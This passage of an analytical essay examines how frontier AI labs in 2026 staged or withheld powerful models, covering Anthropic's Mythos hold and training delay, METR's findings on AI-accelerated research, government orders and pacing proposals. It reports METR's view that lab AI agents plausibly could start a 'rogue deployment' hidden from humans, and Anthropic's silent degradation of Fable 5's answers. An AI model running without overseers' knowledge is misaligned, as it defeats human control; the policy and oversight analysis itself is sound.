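Google kept releasing models in the same weeks. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon scored 61 on a general index cited by Google, two points above Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Google kept the version for security work within Fairwind. It copied, or at least shared, the practice of restricting hacking tools, but competed as hard as before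 with its other models.

Google probably did not release Neon in response to Anthropic's delay. Anthropic first disclosed the later training start in its share prospectus on 26 October, about three weeks before Neon appeared, which is far too little time to build a model. Anthropic was also still releasing models. According to Tech Trenches, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Better evidence will come in 2027, when it should be clear whether Google and OpenAI started large training runs while Anthropic waited.

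OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Sol on the market by mid-November, as Google's comparisons with Neon show. On 30 November it published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, about limits to how far AI should surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work came at a "real competitive cost". Reports on the essay describe proposals for shared standards but no new delay to match Anthropic's.

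OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Rivals who trust the figures could use regular updates to tell whether OpenAI's abilities are still rising during a supposed pause.

Both companies describe their restraint as expensive. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as arguing that shared standards are needed so that caution does not bring "a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI would have less reason to argue this if staff, customers and good publicity fully offset the cost of being careful. Anthropic's shares did rise on the day of its announcement, so market forces may offset part of the cost, but neither company seems to expect them to offset all of it.

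### Whether the strategy also speeds the race

The race to the top works best for a company at the front, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz builds his criticism on this admission, arguing that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so induces its rivals to do both. He thinks Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so in his view the world gets a faster race in return for safety standards that won't protect it. Someone who thinks the practices are good enough might accept that exchange.

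He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this too in a footnote, saying that the race to the top still works without the lead, though less powerfully. The question is therefore how much influence the lead adds and how much it speeds up everyone else, and nobody has measured either. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators when the two companies were roughly level, which suggests that a clear lead may not be necessary.

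Several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic, and Nolan reports that some of them believe it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found evidence that Anthropic itself has sped up. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

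A six-week delay is small compared with that estimate. A company that doubles its pace but loses six weeks of the year still makes about 77% more progress than before. The true slowdown is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic made its rivals faster. OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway, and OpenAI was at the frontier before Anthropic existed. If Anthropic had stayed a year behind, the others might have felt less pressure to release, or they might have moved just as fast with fewer outside evaluators and looser limits on access to hacking tools. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for future decisions, because Anthropic can still choose how much speed to give up. If he is right about the dangers, Anthropic should give up more than six weeks of its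 lead, since it would keep much of its influence in second place and put less pressure on everyone else.

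## Telling caution from competitive strategy

A company can profit from a model that hardly anyone can use, even if restricting access also hurts it in other ways. Some critics think profit is the main reason for the restrictions.

### What a developer gains by holding back

The most obvious gain from withholding a model is publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's June launch, notes that some observers suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology.

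A developer can also charge more for a scarce model. According to the same article, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview, though still twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship. The price could have dropped because the model was no longer scarce, or because the newer models were cheaper to run. The high price probably earned Anthropic little during the preview, since the company had promised up to $100 million of free use.

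A company can use early access to favour its business partners. Google and Microsoft were among the first users of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Google also owns Anthropic shares. However, both companies maintain software that much of the world relies on, so a developer with no ties to them would have picked them too. Google also builds competing models, and a company that only wanted to reward its partners would be unlikely to give its best hacking tool to a rival.

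Serving fewer people saves computing power, which the developer can use for research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

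Rivals also find it harder to distil a model they can't buy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as saying that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though he has also said that distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic. The developer's own researchers can still use the withheld model to build the next one.

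None of these gains shows that a restriction was unnecessary. A pharmacy may make a good profit on the strong painkillers it keeps behind the counter, but keeping them there still makes them harder to steal. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic says it believes the market will reward safe AI. The race to the top depends on this being at least partly true, so evidence that caution was profitable does not show that it was insincere. The motive matters more for predicting what a company will do when caution is no longer profitable.

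### Four tests

Outsiders can't see motives, but they can ask four questions about what a developer did:

- Did the restriction cost the developer anything, once its gains are subtracted?
- Did the developer publish its criteria for access? A company that wants to reward its friends will prefer to decide case by case.
- Did access widen when the stated condition was met? Opening early suggests commercial pressure, and opening late suggests that scarcity pays.
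- Could anyone outside the company check the answers?

A sincere but disorganised company could fail all of these, and a calculating one could accept a loss now to benefit from a better reputation later. The answers therefore help more with deciding how far to trust a restriction than with working out why the company imposed it.

### Amodei's nine decisions

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill that the company had drafted. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Mowshowitz lists all nine in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and quotes most of the reply. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, so the last column of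 the table gives a plausible one.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | What a cynic might suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law | Political risk while regulation was unpopular | Rules that also bind rivals |
| Strict filters on biology | Unhappy biomedical customers | Protection from lawsuits |
| Withholding Mythos-class models from February to June | Much of a several-month lead | Publicity |
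| Arguing that government should be able to block releases | Intense public attacks | A regulator that could stop rivals |
| The dispute with the Department of Defense | Possible serious damage to the company | Goodwill among staff |
| Supporting controls on chip exports to China | Friction with partners it depends on | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term business | Less distillation |
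| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time | Credibility |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the shares | Goodwill before the share sale |

Only the biology filters, the Mythos hold and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers limit who can use a model or what they can do with it. Of these, the filters most clearly put the company at a disadvantage. Amodei writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser rules. Customers can confirm both from experience.

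Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic revenue too. Wang and Soni report that the prospectus attributes customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and calls a continuous series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) argues that the decision was not theatre, because Anthropic gave up sales while its coding business was growing fast and OpenAI was competing hard. He had suspected theatre when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, because he thought OpenAI had nothing at stake. Bau wrote the day after the announcement, so he could not know how long Anthropic would resist the pressure to sell.

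How much Anthropic gave up is much less certain. Amodei counts four months, but a company normally spends some time testing a new model before selling it, so only the delay beyond that counts. Anthropic also raised money on 28 May, while the hold was still in force, at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Investors may have been paying for its other products, or the publicity around Mythos Preview may have helped.

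A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford the lost sales. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by 10%, two months without it would have cost nearly $0.8 billion. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The lost lead may have mattered more than the sales, but Amodei gave no figures for it.

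The hold does less well on the other tests. Anthropic picked its first partners itself, though it later opened a programme to qualifying security professionals. Because it never published a standard for its safeguards, nobody can tell whether June was too early. Checking the lead would require access to several companies' unreleased models. METR has had such access, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its work between March and June with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

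Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on faster AI research, the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy and the leaked bill. Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and two public statements better. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions required substantial sacrifices, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

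Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is more critical of Anthropic. In 2023, when the company was worth around $4 billion, it promised to pause if it could not keep its models safe. It dropped the promise when it was worth $380 billion. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the timing doesn't prove money was the reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the displacement objection as the reason, saying that a commitment by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic stands to gain from accepting that objection.

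### Fable 5's limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, filters checked each request for signs of hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or work on building advanced AI. For most of these subjects, the model refused or passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user saw a message. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 still answered requests about building advanced AI, and Anthropic made those answers worse without telling the user.

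The system card gave examples of the work affected, such as designing the software that trains a large model across many machines. It also listed the methods Anthropic could use: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors to shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. A customer could therefore learn from the system card that Anthropic did this, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

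The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the silent degradation "shockingly hostile", and many developers were angry. Anthropic quickly dropped the practice. It now either refuses requests about building advanced AI or answers them with the weaker model, and tells the user which.

There is a reasonable safety argument for the original rule. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, a developer has reason not to sell it to everyone, and a filter is harder to get around when people can't tell that it has acted. But the rule also hindered Anthropic's competitors while its own researchers had the full model. Anthropic therefore seems to have sacrificed little by adopting the rule, since the main losses were some customers and some trust, and it probably didn't expect to lose much of either.

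The secrecy did more damage to outside checking. A safety researcher testing Fable 5 on machine-learning tasks might have unknowingly measured the degraded version, and a customer could have spent days looking for a mistake that Anthropic had caused. Anthropic changed the rule after a protest, without reporting a new finding about danger. It kept the restriction itself, which suggests it considered the secrecy dispensable.

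*Behold Mythos!* objects even to the open version of the limit, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. The comparison identifies the conflict of interest but leaves out the risk that a model could help developers build more dangerous models, which Windows doesn't pose. The same article considers it reasonable to sell a filtered model to the public and keep the unrestricted one for selected users while security teams prepare. Anthropic could reduce the suspicion that it is protecting its business by letting independent safety researchers, including those who work for its competitors, apply for access to the full model under published rules.

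Another safeguard did have a visible commercial cost. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. Mowshowitz lists problems over data retention, along with unpopular models and strong competition, among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter.

### The November delay and the share price

Anthropic told investors about its training delay five weeks before Amodei's essay of 30 November made it news. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus of 26 October, in which the company disclosed that it had "recently" decided to delay training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The disclosure appeared in the section on risks to shareholders, along with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to its competitors.

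This is fairly good evidence that the delay is real. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and for this reason Tech Trenches, who otherwise mocks the announcement, believes that Anthropic did move something. A risk section is also a poor place to advertise, because few people would have noticed one passage about training in a 335-page filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

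A company's warning that safety measures "could" slow progress is weaker evidence that they would slow it by much. The warning gives no estimate of the slowdown. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public, and they have legal reasons to mention even unlikely losses.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and fell below their first-day price six days later, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). On the day of the essay they rose 15.9%, to $106.45. The rise is not clear evidence that investors rewarded caution, because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches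 puts the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the gain came later in the day. Some of the gain may also have been a recovery from the earlier fall.

The share price on 30 November is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the six-week delay. They had been able to read about the delay since October, so they had already taken any harm they expected into account when they first bought the shares. Tech Trenches therefore goes too far even in inferring that investors did not see the delay as a cost.

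The other main argument that Anthropic's warnings are marketing is their timing. Tech Trenches points out that each warning this year came close to a product launch or a financial event, though he admits he can't prove that anyone planned it. The September essay came ten days before a new model, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. But the article lists four such events between September and November: two model launches, the public prospectus and the listing. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 were within eleven days of at least one event, so two essays published on random days would both have fallen that close to one about 59% of the time.

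The delay does poorly on the tests of stated conditions and outside checking. Amodei has not said what progress would satisfy him in January, and outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait. He suggests in his essay that an independent evaluator could judge which research is exempt, but Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone checks this now. Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort by letting an evaluator confirm when the next large training run began and which projects used the new model during the wait.

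### Use inside the company

METR's report of 5 November is the best outside evidence of how much a developer speeds up its research by using its own models, including those it withholds from customers. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and got data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled relative to a baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025.

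Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence, summarised in the table.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate | About 2 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Readers can't see most of the best evidence |
| Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
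| System card for the model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Leaves out newer unreleased models |
| Informal staff polls | Up to 12 times faster individual work | Quick guesses about individuals, not the company |

METR was confident that the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Researchers told METR that they mostly used models as assistants and that the models had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It might also have underestimated future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

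METR takes no payment for such work, but companies do give it access and let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's control over what to redact is a more serious limit on METR's independence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the redacted details were "commercially sensitive" and might also give others a road map for going faster. A redaction can easily serve both purposes, and readers can't tell which one motivated it.

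METR's central figures allow a rough estimate of how much faster research goes at a developer that withholds a model from customers but still uses it internally. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its researchers would work at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. In four months, they would make progress that once took 4.8 months, while with AI they would make progress that once took eight. This comparison exaggerates the value of any single model, because researchers who lost the newest one would still have the one before. It also uses figures for October 2026, when AI was helping more than it had in the spring.

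Anthropic's 14-day wait has a modest effect on this internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each had triggered the wait, researchers working on new capabilities would have gone without the latest model for 42 days, about a third of the period. They would have lost much less than a third of their progress, since they could have kept using the previous model.

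Holding back a release gives the developer exclusive use of the model, which is a real advantage over competitors that have nothing as good. That advantage was probably smaller against OpenAI, which had comparable models. Anthropic also considers using AI in research very important to its business. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", where AI builds better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic would pursue that plan whether or not it restricted its public models.

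Outsiders can also misjudge the pace of progress when the best models are private. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. In an earlier review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's published evidence alone would probably not have justified the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

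A model can also be dangerous inside the company before its public launch. METR concluded in the spring that AI agents at the companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A developer that announces a strict hold on public release while its staff use the model freely reduces misuse by outsiders but does little about this risk.

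### Regulatory capture

Some critics think the warnings that accompany restricted models are meant to win favourable laws. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued in August that regulation often comes about because rich industry groups persuade governments to write the rules they want. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) also reports that Amodei called this picture too simple and said that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Mark Zuckerberg has warned of regulatory capture too, but Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* notes that his position protects Meta's open-weight models.

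The rules that Amodei proposed in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for tests, evaluators and compulsory waits, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. This concern is fair for a company about to reach the frontier, but it doesn't apply to small developers well behind the frontier. A compulsory wait before using new models in research would also interfere with Anthropic's own business plan.

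The leaked bill is better evidence for the critics. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. It would mainly have protected Anthropic and its large competitors from regulators, rather than keeping new competitors out.

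Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, and that some of Amodei's newer proposals were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's promise to revise the section on state laws and finds the reply inadequate. In June, Amodei had publicly argued that the government should have the power to block releases, and described the attacks on him for it as a drawback. The private draft set such strict conditions on that power that it might seldom have affected Anthropic. The public could compare the two positions only because somebody leaked the draft.

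## Whether shared rules can stop the shift of risk

Supporters of staging often answer the displacement objection by calling it a coordination problem. A developer may be willing to hold back a dangerous model if its rivals do the same, but not if they will use the delay to win its customers. If every capable developer has to release its strongest models in stages, none loses business to the others by waiting, and attackers have fewer comparable models to switch to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the same worry, that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom.

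In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would, which supports this reply. But the rule in the model covers every lab in the race. An American law could not, because some of the developers closest to the frontier are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

### What a national rule would reach

If US law required every frontier developer to stage the release of models that are good at hacking, it would mainly keep customers from switching developers. A bank that could not yet buy Anthropic's newest model could not buy a comparable one from OpenAI or Google either. It might turn to a Chinese model. The law could also forbid American cloud companies to host models that had not gone through the same stages, but customers abroad could still switch.

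The law would probably not change the American labs' technical lead much, because they would all be waiting to release their models and each could still use its own unreleased model for research. They might gain a little on Chinese labs, which learn from American models partly by distilling them. A Chinese lab can distil OpenAI's model when only Anthropic withholds one, but it has to wait if no American company sells a model that strong. A limit on training would be much riskier for the lead, because it would slow the American labs' research while foreign labs carried on.

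Attackers are the hardest group for shared rules to reach. In the earlier worked example, a rival's release after four months reduced attackers' average delay from six months to 5.4. Suppose that rival is American and the law makes it wait the full six months, but a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model after five. The average delay rises only to 5.7 months. If every attacker could switch at once, the law would lengthen the delay from four months to five, giving defenders one more month.

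A national rule could still help with domestic open-weight models. It could require an American developer to offer hosted access for a while before publishing the weights, when staging is most useful, but it could not require this of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

### The June executive order

The US government tried three ways of influencing releases in June 2026. The first was a voluntary approach, set out in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

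The order requires federal agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

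Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places this period before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose, although press reports usually place it before public release. Release under the order would therefore be staged, with the government getting the model first, then the partners, then everyone else.

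The order is weak as a shared rule. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer in a hurry can decline to take part. The threshold also covers only hacking, so it leaves out a model that is dangerous because of the biological information it can provide.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days before. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the Commerce Department issued the order through export controls and cited national security. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for everyone, presumably because a company that sells a model over the internet seldom knows its users' nationalities.

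Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced "a cyber weapon called Mythos", and added that there was some truth in the claim about the model's abilities. His account explains why officials were watching Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5, the version with safeguards, was dangerous.

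Many security experts thought the order was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for it. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Any risks he found were also present in other public models, including Chinese ones, and he thought the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

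Stamos was making the displacement objection against a government instead of a company. If he read the research correctly, it is a good objection to the suspension of Fable 5. It is harder to apply to Mythos 5, because GLM-5.3 still could not match that model at building exploits two months later.

The order also applied to only one company. Customers who lost Fable 5 could buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI the same day, so they could switch as easily as if Anthropic had withdrawn the model voluntarily. Foreign customers had an extra reason to leave, since they had just seen an American model disappear overnight, and no one can withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. The government later lifted the order, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 26 June, two weeks after the order took effect.

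### GPT-5.6's limited preview

On that day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, offered it to only about 20 customers. The press described them as customers the government had approved. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It told Roytburg and Nolan that in practice it sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI did not name the customers and expected to add more the following week.

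OpenAI complied with the procedure but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for later models. Its own tests had put Sol below the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. In trials on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of exploits but did not produce a working one. Still, OpenAI said that uncertainty about the model, for instance when users combine it with other tools, was a reason for a phased release, so the company may have been partly willing to do what the government asked.

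OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. It had already planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before launch, so the government's request may have delayed the public release very little.

The preview was too short to reveal rare faults. If each of the original 20 customers sent 1,000 requests a day, they made 260,000 requests in 13 days, which gives a 23% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million requests. The government could have learned more from its own tests in that time, but neither it nor OpenAI said publicly what result would have stopped the launch.

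### The White House accord

By September, the companies were asking for common rules. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary from AI Central, the 308-word accord has four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify this monitoring, submit to an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

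The accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. AI Central also argues that every signatory that builds frontier models already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord added little restraint. None of its four layers requires a company to delay a release or limit who gets a model, so the accord gave companies no reason to expect their rivals to wait.

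### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay on pacing, meaning slowing frontier development enough for safety work to keep up, proposed a law. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had dealt mainly with release. It called for independent tests of large models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. The November proposals extend this control to training and to use inside the company.

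Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) summarises the five principles. Companies at or near the frontier would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and training. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks. A company would have to wait (60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal) before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Once a model passed a set level of capability, its developer could not train it further or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

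On the same day, Altman and Brockman published two principles. They want limits on how much more capable than people AI may become, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

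| Measure | Force | Release | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | No limit |
| September accord | Voluntary | Monitoring, but no required delay | Monitoring, but no required delay |
| Amodei's testing rule | Proposed law | Testers could block it | Testers could block training |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposed law | No limit | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next |
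| Amodei's thresholds | Proposed law | Could block deployment | Could block training |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposed agreement among labs | No separate rule | Safeguards required before each new level |

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes. Neither proposal requires staged deployment in the strict sense. Under Amodei's testing rule, a company whose model passed could offer it to everyone the next day. Lawmakers who wanted to guarantee defenders a head start would have to add a rule about who gets a model first and for how long.

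The waiting period would be a serious constraint. If Anthropic's three unreleased models of July to October had each counted as much more capable than the last, and had come at even intervals, the 60-day waits would have overlapped and its researchers could never have used the newest model to build a better one. The wait would also affect rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind had the day before credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much more capable", since a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps.

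### Agreements between rivals

Labs that agree with each other to delay their models may break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US law against deals that restrain trade. Suppose three labs agree not to sell a new model before March. Software maintainers may use the time to fix flaws, but customers also have to pay for older models for longer. The terms of the agreement wouldn't show which of these effects the labs wanted.

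Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Officials from the present and previous administrations were also sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so companies need no exemption for it.

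Kanter is probably right about much of what the labs might want to share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 federal policy statement that lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats without much legal worry. But the statement was written for warnings about attacks, and Mondaq doubts that it settles whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Whether restraint shifts risk to other developers depends on that timing, so the statement may not cover the cooperation that would matter most. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinating the rollout of new abilities needs special protection.

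Legislation avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that waits because a law requires it to has not made a deal with its rivals. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to the agreement among labs that Altman and Brockman propose than to Amodei's plan. Labs that don't want to wait for Congress can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

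### Who gets access, and who can afford the rules

A government that helps choose a model's first customers can favour its friends. Companies that were not among the first 20 customers for GPT-5.6 had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government had turned existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also complained of informal licensing without consistent rules.

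The June events gave critics some grounds to suspect political favouritism. Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration, received an order, while OpenAI received a request. But timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic had already released its models when the government acted, whereas OpenAI had shown officials its plans before the launch. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Amodei's June essay proposes limiting the power to block models to four named dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. A staging law could also let any organisation qualify for early access if it maintains important software and meets stated security requirements.

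Rules can also protect large companies from competition by smaller ones. AI Central argues that the signatories of the accord described controls they already had, then suggested that lawmakers might require them. A smaller developer would have to build the same system of auditors and committees from scratch. This is a danger if Congress copies the accord and applies it to everyone. Amodei's November plan mostly avoids it by exempting developers well behind the frontier. Staging is also cheap compared with audits, since a developer mostly has to wait and select its first users, though a small company may find it harder to survive months without sales.

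### Checking that everyone complies

Rules about release are fairly easy to check because any customer can see whether a model is on sale, and a regulator can ask a hosting company for its list of early users. The hardest part is proving that a withheld model hasn't leaked through a contractor or a shared account, as Mythos Preview did.

Rules about training are much harder to check because the work happens inside the company. An inspector would need to know when a training run ended and which projects used the new model afterwards. Staff might also use the model for safety research, which Anthropic's own wait allows, and then use what they learned to make the next model more capable. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the companies. This idea has made some progress without a law, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*, an early December newsletter issue, that OpenAI has announced it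 will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

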